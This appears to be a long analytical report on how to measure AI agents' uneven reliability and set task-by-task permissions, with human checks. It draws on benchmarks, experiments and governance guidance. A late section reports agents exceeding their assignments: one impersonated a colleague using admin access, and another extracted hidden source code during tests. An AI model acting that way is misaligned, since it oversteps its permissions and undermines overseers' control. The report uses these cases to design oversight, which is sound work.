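In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly gave each consultant no AI, access to GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants did 18 small tasks for a shoe company that suited the model, such as thinking up products and writing a press release. Others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed the brand task so that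 GPT-4 would probably get it wrong but a careful person could get it right, because the interview notes changed the conclusion that the spreadsheet seemed to support.

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. On the brand task, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. Graders still preferred the advice written with AI, even when its conclusion was wrong, so a manager who read only the advice might not have noticed the error.

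The brand task was designed to induce mistakes, so the loss of about 19 percentage points should not be taken as an estimate for ordinary consulting. But the experiment does show that skilled people with a strong interest in being right can fail to notice when they are using a model for something it doesn't do reliably.

These results are too old to show where the gaps are now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support staff and found higher productivity on average, but large differences between workers and types of problem. Ethan Mollick, who helped run the consultants' experiment, describes a much newer model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Among other jobs, he asked it to turn a small keyboard into a game console, and it succeeded on the first try. He still thinks AI falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer through simple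 errors, which makes the gaps harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but if he is right, the gaps may also be harder to notice.

### Average quality and local reliability

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) analyzes an economic problem in which users can see roughly how good a model is on average but need to know how reliable it is on their particular task.

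In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer at scattered points. Between two known points it has to interpolate, and the correct answer wanders unpredictably (as a Brownian motion). For a task at x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length, so long gaps are worse. They also take up more of the line, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one.

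Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight. The average span is five metres long, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. An engineer who averaged the spans would call the bridge safe for someone who can tolerate an average of at most six metres, but that person should stay off it. Someone who can see the supports could use only the short spans. Gans values a task at 1 minus the ratio of its expected error to the error the user can tolerate. By that measure, using the AI for everything is worth −0.13 per task, and using it only on the short spans is worth +0.13, averaged over all tasks.

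If the known points lie at random with density λ, the average gap between them is 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ. A user who can't see the gaps should therefore adopt the AI only if they can tolerate an expected error of 1/(3λ), twice the error calculated from the average gap. Doubling the number of known points halves the expected error, but the factor of two remains. This may be why a model's benchmark scores can rise a lot while its users still run into surprising failures.

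Users take time to learn where an agent's gaps are, because they learn only about similar tasks from each attempt. Gans shows that even a user who learns as efficiently as possible learns slowly when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Users may get little benefit from a new model if they can't find the tasks on which it has improved.

This is theory, and Gans doesn't measure the gaps in any real model. The factor of two also applies only to a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight. A benchmark that samples tasks in proportion to how often users face them would give 6.8 metres, not five. A rater can therefore avoid the bias by drawing test tasks from users' real work. Users would still need separate ratings, because an average doesn't show which tasks to keep for themselves.

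### Good engineering, rejected research

Automatic tests can also miss part of what makes work acceptable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to measure that part with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished research paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

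They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data used to build a model for tables. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to repair a bug in the orchestration code, but otherwise the agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

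The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent on the persona question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. On the other question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Its reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

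An AI reviewer criticized the agents' two papers throughout, in 15 rounds of review, and never accepted either. It raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The rejections don't show that the AI reviewer can judge research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected these two bad papers.

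Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. So even people who work on AI research and evaluation were partly wrong about where the agents would fall short.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first set-up is a less likely explanation. They also had to extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts, which gave the agents slightly more help than a strict test of unaided work would allow.

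A rater who gave all this a single rating as "AI research" would have to choose between a high figure for the engineering and a low one for the result. Separate ratings for choosing a question, designing experiments, running them and judging the evidence would show where a person is needed. But most automatically scored tests cover only running experiments and similar work, so they can't supply the other ratings.

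### Two tests of professional work

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), although in both tests experts judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built the first test from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Mazeika (2025) introduced the RLI in *Remote Labor Index* to find out whether progress on benchmarks carries over to paid projects. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork.

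The 84.9% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and counts wins and ties against the professional's version. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than the previous model. Without the previous model's score, that gain doesn't show how often the work is good enough.

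RLI scores have risen fast. The top score was 2.5% when the benchmark launched in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Those two differ by one project out of 240.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared both tests in February with a third, APEX-Agents.

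| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts and made harder for AI models | Real freelance projects |
| Typical work | Research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 3D models, video, audio and design |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| What the agent receives | Only what it needs | Many files, some irrelevant | Only what it needs |
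| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Latest score found | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Brand and Burnham attribute the low RLI scores partly to the length of the projects, but later results make that less likely. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, measured by the hours they had taken the freelancer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. So RLI has no meaningful time horizon, and its developers report a plain percentage instead.

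The kind of output probably explains more. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leans heavily toward multimedia work because reviewers have to be able to see or hear the result, and AI models are weaker at multimedia than at text. It analysed failures by early agents and found poor quality in 45.6% of them, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Many successes were in sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval.

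GDPval and RLI both give the agent everything it needs, so neither shows whether an agent could find the right information in a company's files. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of longer assignments in 11 valuable fields, and the best model scored only 12%. In one finance assignment, the agent has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law, so the 12% average would mislead a buyer in either field. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so a low score there may not mean low ability.

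The scores also depend on the graders. Under30CEO reports that experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of GDPval tasks. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement for RLI. If that figure comes from the early agents, which failed almost everything, it is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

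Replacing the human graders with an AI judge more than doubled the RLI scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety built the judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator, and a judge could see how crude the model was only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A rater could use such a judge to compare agents, but not to decide whether one of them meets a required success rate.

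A client who gives Fable 5.2 projects like these still faces the problem that Gans describes. About four in ten will be good enough, but the client doesn't know which ones and has no freelancer's finished version to compare them with.

### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies can watch their agents do real work, but outsiders can rarely check what the companies report. For its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic rates how autonomously Claude works on different types of AI research and development inside the company, then reduces the ratings to one published figure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

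The 26% figure could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of every type of work, or nearly all of a few types and none of the rest. These two cases would call for very different supervision. Leading a task under supervision also differs from completing it correctly unaided, and the figure doesn't require the work to meet any standard of success. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The trouble with RLI's automatic judge doesn't prove that these ratings are too high, but it is a good reason to have people check a sample.

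METR estimated in November that AI makes Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. This speed-up and the share of work Claude leads can't be converted into each other. If the 26% of work Claude led took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, everything would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from help with the work that people lead, or from growth in Claude's share since August.

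OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

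Those interventions matter a lot when rating how well agents work unaided. Suppose that 70 of 100 such tasks succeed, but people had to step in on 40 of the 70. The success rate with help is 70%, but the agents completed only 30% of the tasks alone. A reader would also want to know what people did, because approving a purchase takes a moment, while spotting a wrong conclusion may take an expert an hour. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the rejected papers of Kirgis and colleagues, because an intern gets a well-defined task from someone else, whereas their agents had to decide what would count as an answer.

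### Newer models and better set-ups

A common reply to disappointing field results is that the researchers tested old models and didn't get the best out of them. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic papers supports the first claim in general, and RLI shows how much a model's age can matter. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects in July, and four months later Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. A manager still relying on the July figure would have seriously underestimated what the best agent could do.

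Poor set-ups have also lowered agents' scores. The first agents on RLI had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects better tools as well as better models. Better tools alone don't explain it, since Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%, as Brand and Burnham note. It isn't clear that more money would have helped the agents of Kirgis and colleagues, which left most of their budget unspent.

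Evidence from the newest models suggests that the gap between tests and real work has narrowed but not closed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Poor judgement also seems to persist in some newer models. Anthropic had expert teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) for demanding work in biology. Graders estimated that the results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But according to thezvi, Anthropic also reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as treating small variations on existing work as more original than they were. This resembles what went wrong with the two research papers, although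 the field and the model are different.

### Checking a rating on one's own work

A rater can address both parts of the reply by repeating the same check whenever the model or its tools change. The check needs recent jobs that the agent hasn't seen, the files and tools it will have on the job, and a judge who would have to use the result. Ideally the judge shouldn't know which work came from the agent, a condition Kirgis and colleagues couldn't arrange.

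Under30CEO advises companies to try each product on five real tasks. That is enough to expose a very poor product, but an agent that succeeds at only 55% of such tasks still has a 5% chance of completing all five.

Suppose the firm with the accounts agent wants to check whether its profile, 92% for matched invoices and 40% for disputes, predicts real work better than the plain average of 66%. It gives the agent 100 new jobs of each kind and mixes the results with its clerks' work. A senior clerk checks everything and accepts 88 of the agent's matched invoices and 29 of its disputes. The profile was wrong by 4 and 11 percentage points, and the average by 22 and 37. With 100 jobs of each kind, the margin of error is about 6 points for matched invoices and 9 for disputes, so the 92% may well be right, while the 40% was probably too high. The firm should lower its rating for disputes and look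 at how the new disputes differ from those in its original test.

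## Setting how independently an agent may work on each task

To decide whether the accounts agent may work alone, its manager needs to know the two success rates in its profile, as well as what correct work is worth, what an error costs, and what a person would charge for the same job. These amounts can differ between task groups even more than success rates do, so the manager should decide about each group separately.

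### When an agent may work unchecked

Suppose correct work on a task is worth V, an undetected error costs L, and a person charges w to do the task correctly. Having the person do it is worth V − w. If the agent succeeds with probability p and nobody checks its work, the average value is

pV − (1 − p)L,

leaving aside the agent's running costs. Delegation is at least as good as manual work if this is no less than V − w. Rearranging gives p(V + L) ≥ V + L − w, or

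p ≥ 1 − w/(V + L).

The right-hand side is the minimum success rate required for that task. It rises with the cost of errors and falls with the cost of human work.

With V = 100 and w = 50, the required success rate is 75% when an error costs 100 and 99% when it costs 4,900. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of task could therefore work alone on the first but not the second.

People make mistakes too, and if the person succeeds only with probability h, the bar becomes h − w/(V + L). For a clerk who gets 97% of the work right, the two bars fall to 72% and 96%. A firm that still demanded 99% from the agent would turn down work that is cheaper even after counting the errors.

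Confirming a rate of 99% takes hundreds of tasks like the ones the agent will do, not an extrapolated time horizon.

### What a check is worth

The manager can also have someone check the agent's work. Suppose a check costs k and catches a share c of the errors, and a person then redoes the caught tasks for w. The average value is

pV + (1 − p)c(V − w) − (1 − p)(1 − c)L − k.

The first term is work that the agent gets right. The others are errors that the reviewer catches and a person redoes, errors that slip through, and the cost of checking. For an agent with p = 0.9 and a check that costs 10 and catches 90% of errors, the values are:

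| Cost of an undetected error | Unchecked | Checked | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 83.5 | 50 |
| 4,900 | −400 | 35.5 | 50 |

When errors cost 100, checking is slightly better than leaving the agent alone. When they cost 4,900, checking turns a large loss into a gain, but it is still better to have a person do the task. With the same check, the best choice depends on the agent's success rate as follows:

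| Cost of an undetected error | By hand is best | Checked is best | Unchecked is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Below 38.5% | 38.5% to 92.6% | Above 92.6% |
| 4,900 | Below 92.7% | 92.7% to 99.8% | Above 99.8% |

The bar for unchecked work is higher here than the 75% and 99% above, because those figures compare it only with manual work.

If errors cost the accounts firm 100 and the other amounts stay the same, the agent's 92% accuracy on matched invoices is just inside the range where its work should be checked. Each invoice is worth 84.8 with a check and 84 without. At 40% accuracy, a dispute is worth 51 if the agent handles it with a check and 50 if a clerk does it by hand, so the choice hardly matters. But in the firm's later trial on new jobs, the agent got only 29% of disputes right. At that rate, a dispute handled by the agent with a check is worth about 44, so the clerks should do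 them.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a similar choice in which workers also decide how thoroughly to check. They prove that the best choice can jump between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation when a worker's skills change only slightly. A small error in a measured rate can therefore change the recommended permission. Near a boundary the loss is small because the two options are worth almost the same, but it is larger if the error puts the agent well past the boundary.

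The formula also assumes that reviewers never reject correct work. If they sent back 5% of it, the value of 83.5 would fall to about 81. The effort counted for a check should also include more than reading the result. Kwa's note for METR lists the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for output and checking it among the things to measure before estimating how much an agent speeds up work.

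### How companies set permission by task

In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced guidance for companies that use AI agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to assess each use of an agent by the likelihood and impact of errors. Errors are more likely when the task is complex or the agent can choose its own steps, and more harmful when the agent can access sensitive data or take actions that are hard to reverse. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually.

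One of its case studies comes close to a profile of permissions. Dayos, a company that automates business software, uses an agent for its own IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
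|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, with no engineer involved |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

These scores cover how serious an error would be and how feasible it is to check the work, but not how often the agent succeeds. An agent that failed at a third of password resets would get the same tier as one that almost never failed. That may be tolerable for password resets, since the user notices at once when a new password doesn't work, but it would be riskier for requests where nobody notices a failure. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in software licences but no error rates for any tier, so it doesn't show whether the agent is reliable enough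 for the freedom it has in the first tier or whether Dayos is too cautious in the third.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a broader scheme for people and AI agents that delegate work to one another. Like IMDA, they would match the agent's freedom to the task, with more oversight where results are hard to verify or actions are hard to reverse. They would also let that freedom change during the work. If an agent slows down, exceeds its budget or fails an intermediate check, whoever delegated the task should consider reassigning it. They warn that monitoring critical tasks can cost so much that a person is cheaper than an agent, as in the example with errors that cost 4,900. They present no experiments, so the paper suggests what to consider but doesn't show that such a system works.

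### Reviewers who miss errors

Some errors are hard to spot, and a check is worth much less if the reviewer misses them. For the agent with p = 0.9, a check that costs 10 has to catch at least two-thirds of errors to be worth doing when an error costs 100. When an error costs 4,900, the check has to catch 93% of errors for checked delegation to beat manual work. The clerks at the accounts firm caught 30 of about 80 wrong payments, or about 38%.

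Huang and colleagues estimate an even lower rate from data on one clinician who read 38 radiology cases. The clinician was fully right on 44.7% of them working alone, the AI system on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output on 39.5%. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. Under their model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, so the 9% is almost no evidence about clinicians in general. Huang and colleagues present the estimate as an illustration of how to fit the model to data.

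Reviewers may also have good reasons to skip checks. Suppose a wrong payment costs the firm 4,900, but a clerk feels it as a loss of only 100, values everything else as the firm does, and catches 37.5% of errors. With an agent that is right 70% of the time, the clerk's best choice is to work by hand, which is worth 50 to the firm. If the firm buys a better agent that is right 90% of the time, the clerk's best choice is to pass on its work unchecked, and the firm loses 400 per job on average. Huang and colleagues show more generally that a more capable AI system can make results worse for the organisation when people are poor at checking, even if they are fully rational. In their model, people check more when they are rewarded for checks that the organisation can observe.

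Reviewers can also lose concentration. MDDI describes automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system too much after it has performed reliably. IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking, or that the agent is good. The profile helps to distinguish the two. The accounts agent got 8% of matched invoices wrong when nobody helped it, so careful clerks should reject close to 8% of its payments, and a rate of 3% would suggest that they are missing errors. A manager can measure how many errors clerks catch more directly by adding invoices with known errors to their queue, as long as someone removes them before payment.

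Asking for fewer approvals may help reviewers take each one seriously. Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, can read files without permission. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, so the user doesn't have to approve every change. A suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has allowed similar ones before. Tencent also lets users relax the rules for projects where errors matter less. These rules set permission by type of action, which works well for risks that depend on the action itself, such as deleting a file. They don't help with an edit that is harmless to the computer but wrong.

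### Unclear tasks and jobs that cross groups

Someone has to decide which group each task belongs to, and a wrong decision gives the agent the wrong permission. Suppose another agent gets 99.5% of routine invoices right and 40% of disputes. It meets the 99% bar for routine invoices, but if 2% of the invoices that arrive as "routine" are really disputes, its success rate on those invoices falls to 98.3%. To stay at 99%, the firm can tolerate only about one misplaced dispute in 120 invoices.

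Dayos has its agent judge how urgent and complex each request is, so if the agent misjudges one, it could act alone when an engineer should have been involved. The company has a reviewer audit a sample of first-tier requests, including how the agent classified them. A cautious rule is to treat an unclear task as part of the weakest group it might belong to. If that sends too many tasks to people, having a person do the sorting may take less work.

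Many jobs combine tasks from a group where the agent is strong with tasks from one where it is weak. Suppose an agent succeeds at the main part of a job 95% of the time but at the last step only 40% of the time, and the two are independent. It then completes 38% of the jobs. With V and L both at 100, delegating the whole job unchecked loses 24 on average. If a person does the last step for 10, delegating the rest yields 80 on average, compared with 50 for doing everything by hand. Handing over the job also takes time, but the arrangement is still better than doing everything by hand if that time is worth less than 30.

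Such a job should therefore have separate permissions for its parts and a fixed point where the agent stops. For example, an agent allowed to match invoices shouldn't start negotiating with a supplier just because it found a mismatch.

Tomašev and colleagues take splitting further with what they call contract-first decomposition. Whoever delegates a job keeps dividing it until someone can verify the result of each part. This makes errors easier to find, but the cost of checking adds up. If a job has five parts and each check costs 10, checking costs 50, which could be as much as having a person do the whole job. They recognise this and suggest that short, low-risk tasks skip the full procedure.

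Where to put the checks depends on when errors begin. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy, and the agents would have repeated it.

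This suggests that a person should check the plan before the agent starts, and that someone other than the agent should look for evidence against its conclusions as it works. Restarting from an earlier point seems less useful than it would be if errors built up over time. The evidence is limited because a language model did the annotation. The sample also contained only failures, so it can't show how many successful runs the same checks would have needlessly interrupted.

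### Actions that nobody can undo

Being able to reverse an error lowers its cost only if someone notices the error in time. Suppose an error costs 4,900 if it stands and 100 if someone catches and reverses it. If people catch 95% of errors in time, the average cost is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 4,900 = 340. With V = 100 and w = 50, the success rate required for unchecked work falls from 99% to about 89%. If people catch only half of the errors in time, the average cost is 2,500 and the required success rate is 98%.

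Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as the software. IMDA contrasts scheduling meetings, which an agent can move again, with sending e-mails to people outside the company. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but cannot take back files that someone copied before the next audit. A firm should therefore estimate how much damage an error can do before anyone is likely to find it.

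Payments are a clear example of a task that an agent should prepare but not complete. A payment in the wrong amount may be hard to reverse, whereas a draft is easy to discard. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that when a failed agent is restarted, current systems for returning it to an earlier state can lead it to repeat completed actions, including payments. A firm can still use a fairly unreliable agent for most of the work, provided the person who approves each payment actually checks it.

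### Agents that exceed their assignment

An agent can also do something it had no permission to do. A success rate doesn't measure this, because it usually records only whether the agent reached the goal.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to someone else, and was still waiting for an answer when the run ended 22 minutes later. The run counted as a failure because the agent never got the code. If the other person had answered and the agent had finished the job, the run would have passed a test of the final result, even though the account still had the wrong name.

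GPT-5.6 Sol did something comparable when it extracted hidden source code during METR's tests in June 2026. Greater competence doesn't remove this risk, and may increase it if the agent becomes better at finding methods its users didn't foresee.

An evaluator should therefore count actions outside the assignment separately, including those in successful runs. But a test can't rule out rare violations. If an agent stays within its assignment in all 300 test runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten violations a month for an agent that handles 1,000 jobs a month.

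So the firm also needs limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions, because an agent may ignore an instruction but can't use a tool it has no access to. In one of its case studies, the company Terminal 3 sets a maximum total before its payroll agent starts each month's run, and separate hardware blocks any payment outside the approved terms. Such limits cap the damage, but the agent could still pay someone the wrong amount within the maximum. How often it makes such errors depends on its success rate.

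### When to rate an agent again

A permission should apply only under the conditions in which the evaluator measured the success rate, much as a driving feature is limited to its operational design domain. If the model, tools or work change, the rate may no longer hold.

A new model can be better on average but worse at one kind of task, so the evaluator should repeat the test for every group of tasks that the agent does with little supervision. Until the results are in, people can check all of the new model's work. If the old agent got 92% of matched invoices right and the new one makes 16 errors in its first 100, the firm should suspect a real decline, because an agent that was still at 92% would make at least that many errors less than 1% of the time.

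The work can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose 90% of the matched invoices are in the firm's own currency, where the agent is right 96% of the time, and 10% are in foreign currencies, where it is right 56% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 92%. If the firm wins customers abroad and the foreign share rises to 30%, overall accuracy falls to 84%. Watching for software updates would not reveal this change, so the manager should also track the mix of tasks. The best response here would be to put foreign-currency invoices in a separate group.

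IMDA recommends that companies decide in advance which changes trigger a review. Its examples include new models and tools, changes in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. A small change to the agent's instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or more freedom for the agent may need a full one. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

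Some changes don't require new tests. If the cost of an error doubles, the firm can recalculate the success rate it requires and compare that with the rate it has already measured. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues say that ExxonMobil could move its data-repair system from acting under supervision to advising only, or back, without reassessing what the system can do.

A firm can also extend permission gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave AI programming agents to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to developers at other agencies. Each stage shows how the agent performs in real use, but results on lower-risk systems are weak evidence of how it will perform on riskier ones. A good record in the first stage is a reason to test the agent on the next kind of work, but the firm would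 still need separate results from that work before dropping the checks on it.

### The case for one conservative level

A firm could avoid much of this by giving an agent the same cautious permission for all its work. Staff would have one rule to remember, and nobody could put a task in the wrong group. An auditor could confirm from a log that a person approved every payment. If tasks were grouped, the auditor would have to reopen the invoices to check that each was in the right group. Zheng and colleagues warn that people may apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. They recommend a few levels that legal, risk and technical reviewers can all understand and that don't go out of date with each new model.

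How much a single level costs depends on which one the firm chooses. Suppose an agent with p = 0.9 does a mix of jobs. An error costs 100 in 90% of the jobs and 4,900 in the other 10%. The other amounts are the same as before. The table compares careful reviewers, who catch 90% of errors, with reviewers like the accounts clerks, who catch 37.5%.

| Policy | Average value with careful reviewers | Average value with weak reviewers |
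|---|---|---|
| A person does every job | 50 | 50 |
| The agent does every job and a person checks it | 78.7 | 45.6 |
| The firm chooses the best option for each group | 80.2 | 77 |

With careful reviewers, separate permissions are better than checking everything by only about 1,450 per 1,000 jobs. A firm could easily spend more than that on testing, sorting and re-rating its task groups, in which case a single level is the better choice. With weak reviewers, checking everything is worse than not using the agent at all, because too many expensive errors get through. Separate permissions let the firm keep the agent away from the 10% of jobs where an error costs 4,900 and let it do the rest unchecked.

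The firm can also keep detailed ratings but allow only a few levels of permission. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, approving the lower levels quickly and reviewing the higher ones more. A few levels are simpler to manage than a separate rule for every task, but giving each agent a single level would still treat all of its tasks alike. Dayos applies its three tiers to types of request instead, so one agent can have different permissions for different work.

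A sensible default for a new agent is to have a person check all its work or do the riskiest jobs themselves. The firm can then make exceptions for large groups of similar tasks where errors do little harm and the agent's measured success rate is clearly above the required level. Small groups can stay at the default, since testing the agent on them would often cost more than the checks it saved.
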